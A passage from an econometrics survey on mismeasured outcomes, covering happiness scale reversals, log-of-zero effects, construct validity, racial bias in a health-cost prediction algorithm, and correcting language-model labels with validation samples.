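The estimators that Meyer and Mittag checked against food-stamp records were similarly sensitive to the assumed curve.

### Outcomes without a natural scale

Happiness, unlike earnings, has no natural unit, which makes it hard to say whether a bad regression has the wrong form or the wrong outcome. Suppose one group has two people with latent (not directly observed) happiness scores of 1 and 5, and another has two people who both score 3.5. The group averages are 3 and 3.5. Replacing each score with its exponential keeps the people in the same order but gives the first group the higher average, 75.6 compared with 33.1.

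If one of these scales were known to be correct, using the other would be an outcome error. If an analyst regards both as acceptable, choosing between them looks more like choosing a functional form. If only the order of the scores means anything, there is no fact about which group is happier on average.

Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argued that most research on happiness is in this position. They granted that everybody uses the survey categories in the same way and that the answers are accurate. One of their examples has two groups:

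| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Group B | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The last two columns come from assuming that latent happiness is normally distributed. With the boundaries between the categories set at 0 and 1, only one mean and one standard deviation reproduce each group's answers. Group B seems happier, but its happiness is also more spread out. Bond and Lang then replace each latent score X by −exp(−cX), where c is any positive number. This keeps everybody in the same order and stretches the differences at the unhappy end. The average becomes

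−exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

where μ and σ are the original mean and standard deviation. With c = 2, group A averages −0.745 and group B −0.767, so group A is now the happier one. Any c above about 1.75 has this effect. If the group with the higher mean has the smaller spread, exp(cX) can reverse the ranking in the same way. Only equal spreads rule out a reversal, and two estimated spreads are practically never equal.

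Bond and Lang's published version (2019) reviewed nine prominent areas of happiness research, and in all nine the data rejected the conditions for a ranking without assumptions about the distribution. In the working paper, the conclusion about whether American women had become less happy relative to men depended on whether happiness was assumed to be normal or log-normal. So did the estimated effect of Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that helped poor families move to richer neighborhoods.

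They did not conclude that happiness surveys are worthless. A researcher who believes that happiness has a long tail of very unhappy people can conclude that economic growth raised average happiness, that American women became happier relative to men, and that the moving experiment worked even better than its evaluators reported. But the researcher can't pick a different distribution for each result without defending the difference.

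### Replies to the happiness critique

One reply is to compare medians. An increasing transformation changes the median person's score but leaves the same person in the middle, so two medians rank the same way on every scale. Chen, Oparina and Powdthavee (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, recommend median regression for this reason. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so many earlier results still hold if researchers reinterpret them as results about medians. In the example, group B's median is 0.60 and group A's is 0.50, and no increasing transformation reverses that order.

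The reply works, but it changes the question to one about medians, and a policy that makes the most miserable tenth of people more miserable need not affect the median. The medians in the example also depend on assuming a normal distribution. Without that assumption, we can conclude from the answers only that the median person in each group is "pretty happy". Chen and colleagues do offer a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution, and used it to find that the Easterlin paradox, the weak link between national income growth and happiness, holds for the United States.

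Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask instead how unusual a scale must be to reverse a result. Their method relies on the fact that, in a regression on scored answers, a predictor's coefficient is a weighted sum of its effects on the chance of answering above each boundary between categories. The weights are the gaps between the scores. If the predictor raises that chance at every boundary, no increasing set of scores can reverse the coefficient's sign.

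In Bond and Lang's example, 81% of group B and 80% of group A are above the lower boundary, and 28% of group B and 20% of group A are above the upper one. Group B therefore ranks higher under any increasing scores for the three answers. The reversal came from what the normal distribution implies about how unhappy people in the bottom category are. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether this matters by asking about life satisfaction on both a categorical and a continuous scale, and found nearly identical regression coefficients. That is reassuring for life satisfaction on a long scale, but less so for a question with three answers.

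When a reversal is possible, Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unequal the gaps between scores must be to produce it. Their measure is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when one gap covers the entire range. Suppose a program moves 5% of people from "pretty happy" to "very happy" and 2% from "pretty happy" to "not too happy". With equal gaps, its effect is positive. The sign changes only if the lower gap is more than 5/7 of the range, and at that threshold the measure is 5/7 − 2/7 = 0.43.

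In a survey to find out which costs are realistic, people in Britain and the United States placed the numbers of a life-satisfaction scale along a line, spacing them to match how they had used the scale. The average cost was 0.17 after corrections for careless answers, and about 36% of respondents said they wanted the spacing exactly equal. This task may reveal more about how people think of numbers than about satisfaction. But a very different method, in which people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, implied a similar cost of about 0.14.

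Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 coefficients from 73 published papers on well-being:

- Some increasing rescaling could reverse the sign of about 60% of the coefficients, but only about 25% could be reversed at a cost of 0.20 or less.
- Among the papers' main results, almost none that were significant at the 5% level could be reversed at that cost.
- Coefficients with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost their significance under mild rescaling, while about 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any rescaling.

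The sizes of effects are much less secure than their signs. Economists often divide the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of log income to calculate how much money would make up for losing a job. In American data on 1.2 million people, assuming equal gaps between points on the satisfaction scale implies compensation of about $226,000 a year for someone on the median income of $54,000. Rescalings that depart from equal gaps by no more than 0.20 give anything from $186,000 to $312,000. All of these figures are implausibly large, but a government that used them to value a jobs program would still need to know which end of the range to believe.

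These findings weaken Bond and Lang's critique as it applies to signs, mostly by adding information that the original surveys lacked. The critique still holds logically, because an analyst with only the survey answers cannot rule out a strange scale.

### Logarithms of outcomes that can be zero

Earnings do have a unit, but a similar problem arises when an economist takes the logarithm of earnings and some people earn nothing. To keep the zeros, many researchers use log(1 + y) or the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(y + √(1 + y²)). When y is large, both are close to log(y) (plus a constant, in the second case). Researchers usually interpret the results as percentage effects.

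Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that this interpretation fails if a treatment changes the share of people with zero. Suppose half of a population would earn nothing without a training program and the other half would earn $20,000. The program gets a tenth of the population from zero to $20,000 and affects nobody else. Its average effect on log(1 + y) depends on the currency unit:

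| Unit of earnings | Average effect on log(1 + y) |
|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 0.30 |
| Dollars | 0.99 |
| Cents | 1.45 |

Multiplying earnings by a factor a changes the effect by roughly log(a) times the change in the share of people with positive earnings. If that share rises by 0.1, switching from dollars to cents adds about 0.1 × log(100) = 0.46 to the effect. A researcher can therefore obtain an effect of any size by choosing the unit.

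Chen and Roth replicated papers in the *American Economic Review* that used the inverse hyperbolic sine. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than its original size.

A different substitute for log(0) would not help. When a change of unit multiplies every value by a, every logarithm should rise by log(a). But zero dollars is also zero cents, so the substitute would have to equal itself plus log(a), which is impossible for any finite number unless a is 1. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) derives this from a more general result about normalizations.

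Chen and Roth prove that no measure of the effect can at once average the effects on individuals, stay the same in every unit, and be computable from the separate outcome distributions with and without treatment. The economist therefore has to give up one of these properties. One option is to express the change in average earnings as a percentage of the average without treatment, which gives up averaging the individual effects. In the example, average earnings rise from $10,000 to $12,000, or 20%, whether measured in dollars or cents. Another option is to state how much a move from no earnings to a job is worth compared with a raise. The measure then depends on the units, but readers can see the choice.

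This assumes that the zeros are real. Chen and Roth note that a zero may instead be a bad measurement of something positive, as when a productive researcher happens to publish nothing in a given year. It then makes more sense to model the measurement error and estimate the effect on productivity itself. The zeros look the same in both cases, so an economist who finds many people with no recorded benefits needs to know whether they received none or did not report them before choosing a remedy.

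### Assumptions that break the tie

Economists can make progress if they know something about how the errors arise. Breunig and Martin use a predictor z that affects the true outcome but has no separate effect on its measurement. It works much like an instrument. People with different values of z may make different errors, but only because their true outcomes differ. They also assume that the measured outcome never falls, on average, as the true outcome rises, and that z is unrelated to the other causes of the true outcome once the analyst controls for other predictors. Leaving those controls aside, the measured mean is then

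m(z) = H(m*(z))

where H is an unknown increasing function. The true mean rises wherever the measured mean rises, so the analyst can learn the direction of every effect. If there are two such predictors, the analyst can also learn the ratio of their effects. By the chain rule, both measured slopes equal the true slopes times the slope of H, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

These assumptions do not settle the earlier examples. The measured means 1, 2.5 and 4 equal 0.25 + 0.75 times the true means 1, 3 and 5. An increasing H therefore links them, so the data are equally consistent with a true slope of 1.5 or 2. From the means 1, 4 and 5, the analyst learns only that earnings rise with schooling.

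To recover the actual curve, Breunig and Martin also assume that the true mean is a sum of separate functions of different predictors, and that the measured mean equals the true mean at two points where the true mean takes different values. The first assumption makes distortions detectable. Suppose a second predictor raises the measured mean by 1 among people with little schooling and by 0.6 among people with a lot. If its true effect is the same for everybody, the difference must come from H, which compresses high values. The two correct points then fix the scale. If the true mean is not such a sum, an analyst would mistake a real interaction between the predictors for measurement error.

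Breunig and Martin applied the method to Germans' forecasts of stock market returns. The survey showed respondents historical returns before asking for their forecasts, and those figures plausibly affected people's beliefs but not how they reported them. Expected returns rose with the historical returns, but less and less steeply.

Another option is to measure the outcome more than once. If interviewers ask about earnings twice and both errors are classical and unrelated to each other, the covariance between the answers equals the variance of true earnings, and the remaining variance in each answer is error. But the average difference between the two answers at a given x is the difference between their biases, b₁(x) − b₂(x), so any bias they share cancels out. If workers with middling schooling overstate their earnings by $10,000 in both interviews, the average difference for those workers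 is zero, even though both answers are too high.

*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) shows that adding more measurements does not remove this difficulty. The paper studies an unobserved predictor, but its reasoning also applies to outcomes. If every measurement distorts the latent variable in the same way, the data are identical to undistorted measurements of a relabeled variable. The paper therefore limits how curved the measurement functions can be and calculates a range of possible answers. An employer's record is likely to be more useful than a second interview, since its errors have different causes from those in the first interview.

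Finkelstein and colleagues also calculate ranges instead of single estimates. They treat the probability of each combination of true and recorded value as unknown and require these probabilities to add up to the recorded shares. The analyst adds assumptions that seem credible, such as a limit on the share of wrong records, and a computer finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest consistent with these constraints. If all the assumptions are linear in the probabilities, every value in between is also possible. The method also covers randomized trials in which the outcome is mismeasured.

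In the earlier food-stamp example, recorded participation was 42% among low-income households and 14% among the others, a gap of 28 points. The true gap was 40 points.

| Assumption about each group's records | True participation (low, higher income) | True gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100%, 0–100% | −100 to 100 |
| At most 20% of households are wrong | 22–62%, 0–34% | −12 to 62 |
| At most 20% are wrong, all false noes | 42–62%, 14–34% | 8 to 48 |
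| At most 10% are wrong, all false noes | 42–52%, 14–24% | 18 to 38 |

Knowing the direction of the mistakes is enough to establish that low-income households participate more. The assumption in the last row gives a narrower range, but it is false in this example because 18% of low-income households misreport their participation, and the range misses the true gap.

A limit on the average error can even show whether the form or the outcome is wrong. In the example with measured means of 1, 4 and 5, the straight line that keeps the largest gap as small as possible has values of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, each 0.5 away from the measured mean. If the analyst knows that the average error in every group is below 0.5, or $5,000, then no straight line can be the true relationship, and a curved model is the right choice. With a limit of $4,000, the slope of the best line through the true means lies between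 1.6 and 2.4. With a limit of $10,000, the true relationship could be straight or curved, so the analyst still cannot tell whether the form or the outcome is wrong.

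## Construct validity: outcomes that record something else

An analyst can limit the average error only by knowing what the outcome is supposed to measure. For earnings this is fairly clear, and employers' records help. But suppose a hospital wants to find the patients who most need care, and uses next year's spending on each patient as the outcome. Even if spending is recorded exactly, it measures need badly if some sick patients cannot get to a doctor, because the treatment they miss adds nothing to spending.

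The outcome error u therefore combines two gaps. Let s be the value a case would have if somebody applied the outcome's stated definition perfectly. Then

u = y − y* = (y − s) + (s − y*)

The first bracket is recording error, the difference between the record and its definition. The second is the construct gap, the difference between that definition and the concept the analyst cares about. Averaging each bracket at given predictors splits the outcome bias b(x) into the same two parts. If the invoices are perfect, y equals s and all of the bias comes from the construct gap.

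Many data sources contain both recording errors and construct gaps. If a clerk links an employer's wage report to the wrong worker, that is a recording error. Even a correct report omits the worker's self-employment earnings, which is a construct gap if the analyst wants to measure total earnings but not if the analyst wants to measure wages. More careful linking reduces only the recording error.

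The subtraction also requires the concept and the record to have the same unit. Spending is measured in dollars, but need has no natural unit. An analyst can express need in dollars, for example as the cost of the care that a patient's illness calls for, or can avoid the subtraction and compare how ill patients are when their predicted spending is the same.

### Definition and observation

Dell and Rambachan make the same division with two kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a definition captures the concept the research question needs, and observational validity is whether a procedure implements that definition. They compare the pair to external validity (whether a finding applies beyond a study) and internal validity (whether it is correct within the study).

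One of their examples is uncertainty about economic policy, which economists measure from newspaper articles. Suppose a researcher writes rules that count only articles on federal policy, and a language model applies them to a million articles. If the model overlooks an article about a federal tax, the measure loses some observational validity. If the research question is about firms that mostly worry about state taxes, the rules are wrong for the question, and even a reader who applied them perfectly would leave out the articles on state taxes.

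Researchers often call expert labels "ground truth", but Dell and Rambachan stress that the term means only that the experts carefully applied the chosen definition. Comparing a model's labels with the experts' can therefore correct recording error, but not the gap between the definition and the construct, because both sets of labels share it.

### Evidence about a concept nobody can observe

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took up the harder problem of validating measures of traits, such as intelligence, for which no correct record exists, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They proposed testing a measure indirectly, by checking whether it behaves as a theory of the trait predicts a good measure should. They called the whole set of predictions a nomological network.

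Convergent evidence supports predictions about what the measure should correlate with, and discriminant evidence supports predictions about what it should be distinct from. For instance, a depression questionnaire should correlate more strongly with a clinician's rating of depression than with an anxiety questionnaire. This comparison is demanding because the two questionnaires share a method, and their scores may correlate only because some people complain more than others on any form.

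Shared methods are a problem for language models too. Dell and Rambachan consider agreement among several models weak evidence that their labels are right, because models that have similar architectures and were trained on overlapping text tend to make the same mistakes.

Dell and Rambachan compare construct validation to partial identification, in which each credible assumption narrows the range of possible answers. Each prediction can rule out some candidate measures, but no single prediction proves that a measure captures the concept. An invented example has four candidate measures of trust in other people. The theory predicts a correlation of at least 0.4 with the amount people lend to strangers in an experiment and at most 0.3 with income.

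| Measure | Correlation with lending | Correlation with income | Estimated effect of schooling on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Before any test, the effect of schooling could be anything from −0.05 to 0.40. The first prediction rules out D and the second rules out C, leaving a range of 0.10 to 0.25. This narrower range depends on the theory being right. If trusting people do earn much more, the second prediction is false and C may have been the best measure. A failed prediction can therefore be evidence against the theory as well as the measure, and Dell and Rambachan warn that this is a serious problem where theory is weak.

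### The algorithm that predicted health costs

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Each place is expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted spending rather than illness, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

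The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

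With R for the score and H for illness in the following year, Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

They then ran the same test with costs in place of illness.

| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Costs, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

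The algorithm met the usual standards, predicting costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Medical tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition adds k dollars to a patient's expected costs, and Black patients cost g dollars less at every level of illness. Then Black patients have g/k more conditions than White patients with the same expected costs. With g = $1,801 and a hypothetical k of $1,500, the difference is 1.2 conditions. A more flexible cost model cannot reduce this difference, because neither g nor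 k depends on the model.

The illness measure also differs from actual illness, because doctors can record a condition only in patients they see. The Black patients made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for the White patients. If doctors missed more conditions in Black patients as a result, the true difference in illness is larger than the study found.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same kind of predictors but a different outcome for each. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model, among patients left out of the training data.

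| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though the middle columns show that each model also predicts the other two outcomes fairly well. A high correlation between two outcomes is therefore poor evidence that one can substitute for the other.

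The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the predictors and training process but predicted an index of health and costs instead of future costs. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The article's abstract also reports an increase from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients receiving extra help, but that result comes from a simulation, not from retraining the algorithm. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill.

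Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

Total spending is a flawed outcome even for a manager who wants the program to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that such programs mainly prevent the emergencies that lead to very expensive care, and don't reduce costs overall. Avoidable costs are closer to the manager's aim, and the model trained on total costs identifies fewer of them than a model trained on avoidable costs.

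### Strokes that nobody recorded

Replacing costs with diagnoses does not remove the influence of access to care, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, showed with the prediction of strokes. They argue that health data measure neither the outcomes nor the predictors perfectly, and that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify the errors. A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor then tests for it and makes the diagnosis. If there are no false diagnoses,

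P(recorded stroke | x) = P(stroke | x) × P(seeks care | stroke, x) × P(diagnosis | stroke, seeks care, x)

A predictor that raises either of the last two factors raises the recorded risk, even if it has nothing to do with strokes. Earlier strokes and cardiovascular disease were, as expected, among the strongest predictors in the study, but so were accidental injuries, colon cancer screening and sinusitis. Colon cancer screening is unlikely to cause strokes, but people who attend screening or see a doctor about their sinuses are probably also quick to seek help for other symptoms.

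Suppose 2% of both frequent and infrequent users of health care have a stroke in a given period. Among frequent users, 90% of those who have a stroke seek care and doctors diagnose 90% of these, so the recorded risk is 1.62%. Among infrequent users, the two rates are 60% and 70%, so the recorded risk is 0.84%. A model trained on these records would correctly predict that frequent users are almost twice as likely to have a recorded stroke. A hospital that mistook this for the risk of having a stroke would direct its attention to frequent users, who already get the most attention.

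Whether a missed stroke is a recording error or a construct gap depends on how the outcome is defined. The record is wrong if the outcome is "stroke", but if the outcome is "a diagnosis of stroke at this hospital", the record is right and the definition is too narrow. In practice, the two differ in whether anyone can get a better record, which is sometimes possible for strokes because later evidence can reveal one that doctors at first missed. Using such evidence, *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) finds that emergency departments in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because physicians tested Black patients less often. The last factor in the formula therefore varies with race, and a model trained on first diagnoses would understate the risk of Black patients relative to others.

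More data on the neglected group would not help if the new records have the same fault. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by deliberately altering seven datasets. They removed some of a disadvantaged group's cases from the training data, changed some of the group's favorable outcomes to unfavorable ones, and varied how well the predictors revealed group membership. They then evaluated the models on unaltered data. Removing cases led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while wrong outcomes combined with predictors that revealed group membership could be far more harmful. A model that can infer group membership can learn the group's lower recorded rate of favorable outcomes, so leaving race out of a model gives little protection.

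### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Sometimes no better record exists, but the analyst can name something that the model should not be predicting. Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalized applications from women's colleges. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives this example and proposes a statistical test to catch such failures before anyone uses the algorithm. The analyst chooses at least one "permissible" outcome, which is a reasonable measure of the concept, and one "impermissible" outcome, such as gender. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm's score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one. If L is the loss, a measure of how bad a prediction was, this is

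H₀: E[L(impermissible)] ≤ E[L(permissible)]

With one permissible outcome, the test has four steps:

1. On a separate set of cases, convert the score into a probability for each outcome. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the outcome as a function of the score.
2. On new cases, calculate the loss for both outcomes. One choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
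3. For each case, subtract the permissible loss from the impermissible one.
4. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, to see whether they tend to be positive. If so, reject the null hypothesis.

When there are several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks all the losses within each case and shuffles them many times to find the average rank the impermissible outcome would have by chance.

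The test allows some correlation between the score and the impermissible outcome, since the concept itself may be related to gender or race. A rejection is evidence that the score predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. Failing to reject is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to data on American law students. A logistic regression used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race from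 an adversary that tried to infer it, also failed.

These failures are hard to interpret because 93% of the students in the data were white, so even a score that contains no information about any student would fail the test. After calibration, such a score gives every student a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median first-year grades. The log loss for race is then −ln(0.93) = 0.07 for each white student, while the loss for grades is −ln(0.5) = 0.69 for every student. Race would therefore appear easier to predict than grades for 93% of students, and the average losses would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades.

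The logistic regression does have a problem, because its score distinguishes students by race better than by grades. If we pick one white and one nonwhite student at random, the white student has the higher score 89% of the time. If we instead pick one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, the student with better grades has the higher score only 63% of the time. These percentages do not depend on how common each group is. The evidence against the second model is weaker. Its score correlated only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes, although correlations are also sensitive to how common an outcome is. A better version of the test might compare how much the score reduces each loss below that of a constant prediction.

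Coston's other application was to COMPAS, a commercial score meant to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend, using data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed the age test with a p-value near 1. For race the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 after correcting for two tests. Fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, and this imbalance may have contributed to the age result. But the score separated young defendants from older ones almost as well as it separated re-arrested defendants from the rest.

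If the p-value for race had been slightly lower, COMPAS would have passed that part of the test, but this would not have made re-arrest a good measure of reoffending. Coston points out that many crimes go undetected and that police are more likely to arrest members of some groups for the same behavior. Arrest records, like stroke records, depend on detection as well as on the event. Suppose police arrest only people who have offended. If arrests follow 30% of offenses in one neighborhood and 15% in another, residents of the first are re-arrested twice as often as residents of the second who offend equally often. A score could predict these re-arrest rates perfectly and pass every discriminant test. To detect the problem, the analyst would need convergent evidence from a source that does not depend on the police, such as a survey of crime victims.

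### Does a latent concept have a true value?

All of this assumes that the construct has a true value, y*. A stroke happens whether or not anybody diagnoses it, but it is less clear that each patient has a true amount of health need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. If y* does not exist, the construct gap s − y* is undefined, and an objector can say that the gap is only a disagreement about words.

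The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic version of this view, known as operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it, so length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly two concepts. Health costs and chronic conditions would then also be two concepts. Each measure would fit its own concept perfectly, so the only error left would be recording error.

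Operationalism usefully makes researchers say exactly what they did. Dell and Rambachan consider a modern form of it, in which a researcher defines a concept as the output of one language model with one prompt. They grant that this is consistent but find its consequences hard to accept. Two economists who worded their prompts differently would be studying different things, and their results would not be comparable. Dell and Rambachan also cite a replication of labeling tasks from 21 published studies, in which a handful of prompt rewordings could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant, and under operationalism none of those contradictory results would be wrong.

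The view also does not help the hospital decide whether to give places to patients with high costs or to patients with many illnesses, because neither set of operations contains a reason to prefer it to the other.

Realists reply that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the measurements. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defended this position in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). It fits strokes well, but for trust or health need it requires the analyst to show that a single attribute underlies the measurements, and the objector doubts that one does.

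The hospital study shows the direction of the bias without settling whether health has a true value. At equal scores, Black patients were sicker on average by all five medical measures. Because averages add, they were also sicker by any weighted sum of the five that puts positive weights on severity. Some comparisons of happiness similarly hold for every increasing set of scores. The size of the bias does depend on the weights, so the objection holds for size. It could also apply to the direction if somebody defended an index that gave great weight to other illnesses. In the sample as a whole, for example, doctors had recorded an underactive thyroid in 9% of White patients and 5% of Black patients.

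### When a construct gap does little harm

An analyst can sometimes ignore a known construct gap because, like any other outcome error, it biases the slopes only if its average varies with the predictors. For example, an economist may want to compare total compensation between groups but have data only on pay, which omits employers' pension contributions. If those contributions are the same for everybody, the differences in pay between groups equal the differences in total compensation.

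For some purposes only the ranking matters. A program with 100 places needs to know which 100 patients have the greatest need, and expected spending identifies them correctly if it rises with expected need in the same way for everybody. In the hospital, that relationship differed between Black and White patients. Using the earlier figures of $1,500 for each condition and $1,801 less for Black patients, expected spending is $4,500 for a White patient with three conditions and $4,199 for a Black patient with four. Spending ranks patients correctly within each group but not across the two. To detect this error, the hospital needs some direct data on illness and has to examine each group separately, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

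The gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest also depends on the question. An insurer that must set aside money for next year's bills wants to predict spending, and the original algorithm predicted the right outcome for that purpose.

Recording error and the construct gap can also offset each other. Suppose employers contribute $5,000 more to pensions for graduates than for other workers, and graduates overstate their pay in a survey by $5,000 more than other workers do. The difference in reported pay then equals the difference in total compensation. An economist who replaced the survey answers with perfect payroll records would remove the recording error but understate the graduates' advantage in total compensation by $5,000.

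## Correcting a measured outcome with validation samples

Economists rarely have payroll records for every worker in a survey, but they can often get them for a few hundred. If they choose those workers at random, this validation sample is enough to correct estimates from a much larger set of cheap measurements.

Suppose an economist wants to know how many of 100,000 newspaper articles discuss uncertainty about economic policy. A language model labels all of them and marks 32% as yes. Readers who follow written rules would do better but have time for only 400 articles, which the economist picks at random. As before, y is the recorded label and s is the label that a perfect application of the rules would give. Assume for now that the readers make no mistakes. Since s = y + (s − y) for every article, and averages add,

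E[s] = E[y] + E[s − y]

The economist can estimate the first term from all N articles and the second from the n articles that the readers checked:

corrected average = mean of y over all N + mean of (s − y) over the checked n

The model's mistakes can follow any pattern, because a random sample contains them in the same proportions, on average, as the full collection. Here are some invented results for the 400 articles:

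| | Readers: yes | Readers: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 88 | 32 | 120 |
| Model: no | 8 | 272 | 280 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

The mean of s − y is (8 − 32)/400, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected share is 32 − 6 = 26%. Its standard error follows from

SE² = Var(s)/N + Var(s − y)·(1/n − 1/N)

The first term would remain even if the readers had checked every article. The second arises because they checked only n, and it is small when the model's errors vary little. Here Var(s − y) is 40/400 − 0.06² = 0.096, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

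| Estimate | Share of articles | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 32% | 0.15 |
| Readers' labels alone | 24% | 2.1 |
| Corrected average | 26% | 1.6 |
| Corrected average with a weight of 0.7 | 25.4% | 1.4 |

The model's labels alone give a very precise but biased estimate. The model marked 32% of all articles as relevant but only 30% of the articles the readers checked, so the readers' sample probably contained slightly too few relevant articles. The corrected average is therefore higher than the readers' own.

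The last row uses a formula from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which adds a weight λ:

mean of s over the checked n + λ·(mean of y over all N − mean of y over the checked n)

With λ = 0 the economist ignores the model, and with λ = 1 the formula gives the corrected average above. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. When N is large, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is close to the slope from regressing s on y, which is 0.7 here. If the labels are worthless, the slope is near zero and the economist loses no precision by using them.

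The value of the cheap labels depends on ρ, their correlation with the trusted ones. With a large N and the best weight, n checked cases are worth about n/(1 − ρ²). In the example ρ is 0.76, so 400 readings are worth about 930. The gain can be much smaller. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that added 100,000 answers simulated by a language model to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of only about 0.35.

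Correction can also make an estimate worse. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting an already adequate measure raises its mean squared error. If the model's mistakes had cancelled out, correction would have raised the economist's standard error from 0.15 points to 1.6. But the economist cannot distinguish a bias of zero from a bias of two points with 400 readings, so an economist who skips the correction because a check found no significant bias may still report an interval that is far too narrow.

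### From payroll records to language models

The idea is much older than language models. Statistical agencies have long used small, expensive surveys to correct cheap census answers, and Dell and Rambachan trace its use in economics to Bound and Krueger's payroll comparison. Chen, Hong and Tamer (2005) showed how to use auxiliary data of this kind in a wide range of models, including nonlinear ones, even when the errors are related to the true values. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives simple procedures for cases where a machine-learning system supplies the cheap measurements. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about that system, and they cover quantiles and regression coefficients as well as averages.

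Dell and Rambachan treat this as a missing-data problem. Every article has a trusted label in principle, but most of these labels are missing, and the model's label is a guess at the missing value. Economists can then use the theory of missing data that the statistician Donald Rubin began in the 1970s.

### Correcting a slope

For regressions, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, start from the fact that the error's own slope on x adds to the estimated slope, as it did for survey earnings. The correction therefore takes two regressions:

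1. Regress the cheap label on x in the full data.
2. Regress the error, y − s, on x in the validation sample.
3. Subtract the second slope from the first.

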